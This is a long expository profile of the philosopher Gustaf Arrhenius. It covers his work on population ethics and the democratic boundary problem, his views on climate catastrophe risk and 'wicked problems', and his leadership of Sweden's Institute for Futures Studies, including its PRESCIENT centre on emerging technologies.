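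They blamed the judgement about small risks. Somewhere in the series, a line separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes, and it may be reasonable to refuse any risk of crossing it for a small gain. Because the line is vague, nobody can point to the step where the judgement fails, so it seems to hold at every step. Similarly, in the old puzzle of the heap, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does.

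This preserves transitivity, but the argument is more convincing for lives than for incomes, since it is hard to believe that one dollar a year could matter so much. A defender of the two-number theory might also try this argument against Thornley, by refusing to accept any increase in someone's risk of losing autonomy. But that would be harder to justify, because in Thornley's cases the competing benefits can go to any number of people.

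### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Many people think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Philosophers call this the person-affecting restriction. It seems to offer an easy way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because if existing is never better for a person than not existing, a huge drab population is not better for anyone than a small flourishing one.

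But the combination has an awful consequence. Suppose we must choose between a future in which everyone born has an excellent life and one in which everyone born has a hellish life. Different people would exist in each future, and the choice makes no difference to anyone alive today. If existing is never better or worse for a person than not existing, the excellent future isn't better for anyone, and the restriction implies it isn't better at all. So anyone who wants to keep the restriction has good reason to say that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

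The Oxford philosopher John Broome had argued that this is impossible:

1. Suppose that it is better for a person to live than never to have lived.
2. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.
4. So it cannot be better for her to live than never to have lived.

The same reasoning would show that a life of torment is not worse for anyone than never existing.

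In *Better to Be Than Not to Be?* (2010), Rabinowicz and Arrhenius reject step 2. "Better for" relates a person and two states of affairs, and all three must exist for the relation to hold. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they come about, so when a person is alive, existing can be better for her than not existing. If it is, then not existing is worse for her than existing, but it does not follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed, since the relation would then have lacked one of its members.

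Rabinowicz had suggested this reply to Arrhenius, Broome, Bykvist and Erik Carlson in conversation at a workshop in Leipzig in 2000. Arrhenius had made a similar point in his Toronto thesis, which he and Rabinowicz date to 1999. In 2010 they conceded that their view departs from ordinary usage, because people who call one outcome better for someone are normally ready to add that the other would be worse for that person if it came about. In *The Value of Existence* (2015), they put this down to habit, since people usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way, and the inference holds in those cases.

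Bykvist had already replied to the idea in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* (2007). He agrees that a life can be good or bad for the person who lives it, so creating a miserable person does harm them. He denies only that it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He argues that a benefit must be something a person can enjoy. If one state is better for you than another, it must still be better for you when you are in it, and nobody can be in a state of non-existence.

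His second objection is that the theory is useless for deciding what to do. Suppose that an act is wrong if its outcome is worse for someone and better for nobody, and that it is not wrong if its outcome is worse for nobody. If you create a person who will be miserable, there is someone for whom existing is worse, so the act is wrong. If you don't, there is no such person, so the act would not have been wrong. Its wrongness therefore depends on whether you do it. And if you have to create one of two miserable people, whichever you choose, you will have acted wrongly and the other choice would have been right.

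Bykvist admits that changing the principles would solve this problem, and in 2015 Arrhenius and Rabinowicz made such a change for judgements of value. Following the Danish philosopher Nils Holtug, they count one outcome as better than another only if it would be better for someone who would exist in at least one of the two. A miserable person who is never created then still counts, and the ranking no longer depends on which outcome happens. Bykvist would ask why anyone should bother, since a theory that counts only how good or bad lives are for the people who live them gives the same advice more simply.

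Arrhenius and Rabinowicz still disagree with Bykvist about what "better for" means. They suggest that one outcome is better for you than another if your guardian angel, who cares only about you, would prefer it for your sake. The angel would surely rather you never existed than lived in agony. Bykvist agrees, but he thinks this is because the angel wants to prevent bad things from happening to you. Non-existence prevents them, as a vaccine prevents a disease, but in his view it doesn't leave you any better off.

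Later papers narrowed the dispute. Bykvist (2015), in *Being and Well-Being*, improved Broome's argument by asking whether a state could *make* things better for you. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), Bykvist and Campbell argued against Ingmar Persson that one thing can be better for someone than another only if both have some value for them, just as one thing can be taller than another only if both have a height. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that a person has no welfare level, not even zero, where she does not exist, so they have to treat comparisons as more basic than levels of value, as many philosophers influenced by measurement theory do. Neither side has shown that the other's view of comparison is incoherent, but Bykvist's seems closer to how people normally think about being better or worse off.

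Their answer also makes the repugnant conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose ten people live at level 100, and a change raises them to 101 and adds 10,000 people at level 1. If existing can be better for a person than not existing, this change is better for everyone, because the ten gain a little and the others have lives worth living. It is hard to deny that a change that is better for everyone makes the outcome better. Moving all 10,010 people to level 2 would then make welfare equal and raise the total from 11,010 to 20,020, which seems at least as good. By transitivity, 10,010 people at level 2 are better than ten people at level 100, and the same reasoning applies to any number of excellent lives if the larger population is big enough. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that this may be either a new argument for the repugnant conclusion or a reason to distrust the principle that what is better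 for everyone is better.

### From the energy report to the handbook

Despite these disagreements, Arrhenius and Bykvist have worked together for three decades. Their report for NUTEK, *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations: Moral Aspects of Energy Use*, came out in Uppsala's philosophy preprint series in 1995. Interpersonal compensation means letting gains to some people make up for losses to others. Whether this is acceptable is a pressing question in energy policy, because the people who use the power and the people who live with the waste or the warmer climate may be born centuries apart. Several conditions in Arrhenius's theorems concern the same question.

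Arrhenius and Bykvist's largest joint project is *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022), which they edited with Tim Campbell, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies, and the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. It includes Arrhenius's chapter on population paradoxes without transitivity.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö wrote the entry on the repugnant conclusion in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which first published it in 2006. The entry sets out eight ways of dealing with the conclusion, the last of which is to accept it.

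Tännsjö had defended that option in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002). He argues that people misjudge lives barely worth living by imagining wretched ones, which are probably not worth living at all. In his view, even comfortable people in rich countries seldom rise far above the level where life is just worth living, because good and bad experiences mostly cancel out. The huge population would then consist of people living roughly as we do, which he does not find repugnant.

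This makes the larger population look better without making the small one look any worse. The people in the small population can have lives far better than anyone has ever had, and many people would still hesitate to trade those lives for any number of ordinary ones. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem is a more serious problem for Tännsjö, because it requires rejecting the very repugnant conclusion, in which some of the larger population are in agony. As a total utilitarian, Tännsjö has to accept that conclusion, and nothing he says about ordinary lives makes it easier to accept.

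In 2021 Tännsjö was one of 29 philosophers, economists and others who signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short statement in *Utilitas* with Stéphane Zuber as first author. Broome, Ng, Fleurbaey and Campbell also signed it, but Arrhenius did not. The signatories agreed that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not claim that the conclusion is true or that total utilitarianism is correct, and they disagree about which theory is best. Anyone who accepts their statement has a reason to reject one of the conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, but his 2011 theorem is unaffected.

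## Directing the Institute for Futures Studies since 2014

When Arrhenius took over the Institute for Futures Studies on 1 November 2014, he became responsible for research well beyond philosophy. The institute grew out of a debate in the 1960s about how people's way of life affects future generations. According to the institute's *About us* page, the Swedish government founded it in 1973 as part of the Prime Minister's Office and made it an independent research foundation in 1987. The government still pays a subsidy and appoints the board's nine members. The board appoints the director, who writes and leads a research programme for four to six years at a time. Most of the institute's researchers work within that programme, so the director has a lot of influence over what they study.

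### Two research programmes

When Arrhenius was appointed director, the Institute for Futures Studies announced that he planned research on climate change and future generations, democracy, new technologies, and race and gender bias. His first programme, "What Future? Challenges and Choices in the 21st Century", ran from 2015 to 2020. Directors usually leave after about six years, but the board extended his term to 2026, as the institute reported in *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018). His second programme, *Mänsklighetens vägval* (roughly "Humanity's Choice of Path"), covers democracy, technology, society and future generations.

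The institute has grown a good deal under him. In 2019 its staff rose from 83 to 97 and its turnover by 14 per cent, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2019*. By 2024 it had 108 employees and 74 research projects. The institute's yearly activity report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025), values that year's research at SEK 74 million, up from SEK 62 million in 2023. The researchers produced about 130 articles and book chapters. Many of the staff work part-time, so the headcount somewhat overstates the institute's size.

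Much of the institute's newer work is far from Arrhenius's own field. The criminologist Amir Rostami leads a five-year consortium on organised crime, and the anthropologist Janine Wedel studies Russian influence operations. The sociologist Jan O. Jonsson won SEK 40 million from the European Research Council to study how young migrants integrate. His project covers 5,000 pupils in 100 Swedish schools and will run for 15 years. In 2025 the environmental research foundation Mistra granted SEK 40 million to the first phase of Mistra Clean, which the institute hosts, according to Mistra's *årsredovisning 2025* (2026).

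### Who should have a vote

Arrhenius's main contribution to research on democracy began a decade before he became director. Democratic theorists hold that a people should govern itself, but they rarely explain who belongs to the people. A vote can't settle this, because someone must first decide who may take part in it, and that decision raises the same question again. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, a draft of the paper he published the next year, Arrhenius (2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats and still disagree about who should vote. The unionist might accept a referendum in Northern Ireland or in the whole United Kingdom, but the nationalist would object that both electorates depend on an illegitimate border.

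The political theorist Frederick Whelan had concluded that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and the group has to exist first. Arrhenius replied that Whelan had confused two ideas of democracy. In the first, democracy is a practical method that people adopt because it serves some further ideal, and that ideal should determine who votes. A utilitarian, for example, would give the vote to whichever group would bring about the most welfare. In the second, democracy is itself an ideal, which Arrhenius thinks is best understood as a just distribution of influence. Such an ideal can include its own answer to the boundary problem.

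He favours the all affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. He suggests that a decision relevantly affects people when their interests are at stake. On this view, Icelanders should have no influence over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they should have some over the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer.

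He also sketches a test for influence. In a choice between A and B, a person has some influence if there is a possible combination of everyone's preferences in which the group chooses A if and only if that person prefers A. Having a vote does not guarantee influence. If one of three people has three votes and the other two have one each, the first person decides every majority vote, so the other two have no influence.

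The hair spray case also shows how the principle fails as a rule for running elections. Nobody could organise a worldwide vote on whether teachers in Waco use hair spray, and the electorate would have to change from one decision to the next. Whelan and the political scientist Robert Dahl had both pointed out this difficulty. Arrhenius accepts that the principle is unworkable as a method but argues that it can still be correct as an ideal for judging real institutions. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, accepted this reply to Whelan.

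The reply answers Whelan's objection to democratic theory, but it is less useful for settling an actual dispute. Everyone in Northern Ireland has interests at stake in its future, and so do many people in Great Britain and the Irish Republic. Until someone says how much influence each group should have, unionists and nationalists can both appeal to the principle.

Its main rival gives the vote to everyone the law binds. Arrhenius objected that this leaves out too many people. Swedish nuclear safety rules did not bind the Danes, even though there were nuclear plants on the Swedish coast just across from Copenhagen. He makes a similar point against letting each state's residents decide that state's affairs. Suppose the United States holds a referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon over Nevada or near the border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. American voters would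 probably choose the border, and Mexicans would have no say.

Arrhenius returned to the subject in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), remarking that practical examples had multiplied since his first paper. They included Scotland, Catalonia, Britain's exit from the European Union, and Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, in which city residents could vote but many suburban commuters could not. Arrhenius also noted that the economist Joseph Schumpeter's definition of democracy, as a competition between leaders for the people's vote, does not specify who the people are.

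Arrhenius wrote the institute's 2024 study of the two principles with the political philosopher Robert Goodin, an affiliated researcher there. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) tried to find the most convincing version of the view that people should vote on the laws they are subject to. The activity report illustrates their difficulty with Bavarian rules on sausage-making, which exist to protect consumers. Strictly speaking, only sausage-makers are subject to these rules, so only they would vote on them. Including everyone who would be subject to the rules if they made sausages in Bavaria would give the whole world a vote.

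Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that being subject to a law is just one way of being affected by it, so the all affected principle is needed as well. They would extend the vote to resident non-citizens, convicted criminals and people abroad whom the laws affect enough. Arrhenius had argued for a similar view twenty years earlier, but the case against the rival principle is now much more thorough. Deciding who is affected "enough" still depends on the old question of how to weigh different interests.

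Other theorists remain divided. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, calls the two principles the "front-runners". A 2022 collection from the Institute for Futures Studies includes a defence of the subjection principle by the philosopher Vuko Andrić and an earlier paper by Goodin and Arrhenius. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues that one cannot settle who should vote without also settling where the decisions apply and which issues the voters may decide. In the case of the congestion charge, commuters have a strong claim to a vote on the charge itself, but a weaker one if the same ballot also covers the city's nurseries.

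### Unlikely catastrophes

In a lecture at the Swedish parliament, which the institute summarised in *The great challenges of the future*, Arrhenius argued that democracies are biased towards the present because the vote cannot be extended to people who do not exist yet. He proposed creating institutions that represent the future. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and Finland has a permanent parliamentary committee on long-term issues. From 2001 to 2006, Israel had a commission that could delay legislation by intervening on behalf of later generations, a power he considered effective. Israel's example also suggests that such bodies are fragile, since today's voters and politicians can abolish them.

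In the same lecture he compared climate policy with air safety. He said that if airlines accepted the level of risk that governments accept for six degrees of warming, planes would fall out of the sky every day. With 100,000 flights a day, even a one-in-a-thousand risk per flight would mean about a hundred crashes daily. But the comparison leaves out the cost of reducing the risk. Whether a reduction is worthwhile depends on that cost as well as on the possible damage, and both are extremely high for climate change.

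He developed the argument at the 2026 Rausing Symposium, which the Royal Physiographic Society organised in Lund. According to the institute's report, *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes* (2026), he argued that climate models and economic analyses focus too much on likely outcomes. Unlikely disasters can still justify precautions, which is why people buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

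Suppose, for example, that some level of emissions has a 95 per cent chance of causing damage of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of causing damage of 100. The most likely damage is 1, but the expected damage, the average weighted by probability, is 5.95. A government that planned only for the most likely case would underestimate the expected damage by a factor of about six.

Cutting emissions is more like fireproofing a house than buying fire insurance, because insurance pays out after the fire and nobody could compensate humanity for a climate catastrophe. Arrhenius's basic point still holds, but it does not determine how much a government should spend or which risks it should refuse altogether. He wants an open debate about those questions.

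Arrhenius has said that support for climate measures increases with concern, citing a new study from the institute of about 9,000 people in 14 countries. Among the most worried, only 3 per cent had low support for such measures, compared with 41 per cent among the least worried. He was responding to some people's fear that talk of catastrophe will frighten the public into giving up, and said the data show no paralysing effect.

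If the first claim means that worry itself raises support, the second claim is better supported. If fear made many people give up on climate policy, the most worried group should contain many of them, but it contains very few. The correlation does not show that frightening people makes them more supportive, however. People who already favour climate measures may read more about the dangers and worry more as a result, or political views may explain both the worry and the support. People could also be too frightened to act and still tell an interviewer that they want higher carbon taxes. A better test would give randomly chosen people more or less alarming information and then follow what they do.

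### The trouble with "wicked problems"

Climate change is also a standard example of a "wicked problem", a term the design theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for social problems that resist solution. They listed ten features of such problems, including that nobody can define one conclusively, that every attempt to solve one has lasting effects, and that each is essentially unique. They contrasted wicked problems with the "tame" ones they thought science and engineering deal with. More than 90,000 academic articles now use the term.

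Arrhenius and the philosopher Joe Roussos, a colleague at the institute, think researchers would be better off without the concept of "wicked problems". They first argued this in a working paper, *Wicked Problems* (2021), and then at length in Swedish in *De lömska lömska problemen* (2025). The institute published an English version, *The wicked, wicked problems*, in June 2026.

One of their objections is that Rittel and Webber had a crude picture of science. Natural scientists also face poorly defined problems with no clear test for a solution, and social scientists can learn much more about policies than Rittel and Webber allowed. For example, Rittel and Webber said that planners cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Arrhenius and Roussos reply that planners can correct a badly built motorway, and that every motorway is unique only in the way every patient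 is. Medicine works because patients are similar enough for doctors to learn from one case to the next. They also mention Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty.

They also object that the definition is too vague. Several of the ten features seem to apply to every social problem, so on a generous reading every social problem is wicked, while on a strict reading, which requires all ten features, almost none are. The list omits political conflict, which later writers often treat as central to wicked problems. Other researchers have proposed shorter definitions, but Arrhenius and Roussos argue that these have only made it harder to know what anyone means by the word. They conclude that "wicked" is a dramatic label with no clear implications for research or policy.

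The criticism of the ten-point list is convincing, but the term may still be usable, because a researcher could adopt one of the shorter definitions and say so. Rittel and Webber's point about trial and error also fits climate change better than motorways. Economists can try out a poverty programme in some villages and compare them with others, but there is no second planet on which to test six degrees of warming. Arrhenius's warnings about catastrophe are so urgent partly because nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

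### Technology and PRESCIENT

In his foreword to the 2024 activity report, Arrhenius wrote that the institute's research on technology now focused more clearly on AI and political power. The political scientist Eva Erman had begun a six-year project on how automated decisions by public authorities affect democratic legitimacy. Other researchers were studying AI in recruitment and health care, and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had a large grant to examine how to define artificial general intelligence.

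The foreword also describes the Mimir Center, a group at the institute that studies humanity's long-term survival with money from the donor organisation Effective Giving. Arrhenius says the group has found how a global system of governance could radically reduce existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, but he does not explain how such a system would work. He also reports a surprising conclusion from another project, that the world's population could be falling exponentially as early as 2060, and warns that the world has no plan for this.

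The institute's newest venture in this field is the Centre for Prediction, Research and Evaluation of Societal Consequences in Emerging New Technologies, or PRESCIENT. Arrhenius leads it with the sociologist Pontus Strimling. The institute's *PRESCIENT* page lists sixteen other researchers, including Bykvist, Roussos, Erman and Hattiangadi. The centre aims to understand the effects of new technologies before they are in general use and to help governments, companies and communities steer them. It focuses mainly on AI but also covers biotechnology, quantum computing, synthetic biology and robotics.

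The centre divides its work into four parts:

- **Prediction.** Researchers will forecast effects on jobs, the economy, inequality and social cohesion, and state how uncertain each forecast is.
- **Ethics, political theory and decision theory.** Philosophers and political theorists will assess which futures are desirable and how to make decisions when the probabilities are unknown.
- **Policy analysis.** Researchers will develop scenarios and recommendations for decision-makers in Sweden, the EU and elsewhere.
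- **Prototypes.** Engineers will build open-source models, simulations and other tools in a laboratory at the centre.

The centre argues that companies concentrate on near-term products and leave gaps in research on employment, governance, geopolitical stability and, "above all", "safety and alignment with fundamental moral values". But AI safety is not one of the four parts. Most of the listed researchers are philosophers and social scientists, so the centre seems better placed to study what AI should be aligned with than how to align it.

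PRESCIENT plans to fund most of its work with long-term grants and to protect its independence with strict neutrality clauses when it works with companies. Its intended partners include Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The centre's measures of success are media coverage, citations in laws and policy papers, academic citations and the use of its tools. They do not include the accuracy of its forecasts.

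These positions are the centre's. Arrhenius has said much less about AI under his own name, and does not appear to have published an op-ed or given an interview about it. Apart from the foreword, his clearest statement is a passing one in the article with Roussos, which lists the social consequences of technologies such as AI among the complex problems that threaten humanity's long-term future. The institute comments on AI regularly. Its *News* (2026) page for October and November includes items on employee ownership as a response to automation and on OpenAI's accidental breach of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

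### Present roles

The institute still described Arrhenius as its chief executive in May 2026. His extended term ends this year, but the institute announced neither a renewal nor a successor in the ten news items it published between 25 May and 19 November. The decision belongs to the board. Its new chair is Tobias Krantz, a former minister for higher education and research, whom the government appointed from 23 April 2026 until the end of 2031 (Institute for Futures Studies, 2026). A new director would normally write a new research programme.

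Arrhenius also remains professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and joint leader of PRESCIENT. It is unclear whether he still holds the honorary professorship he received from Aarhus in 2014.
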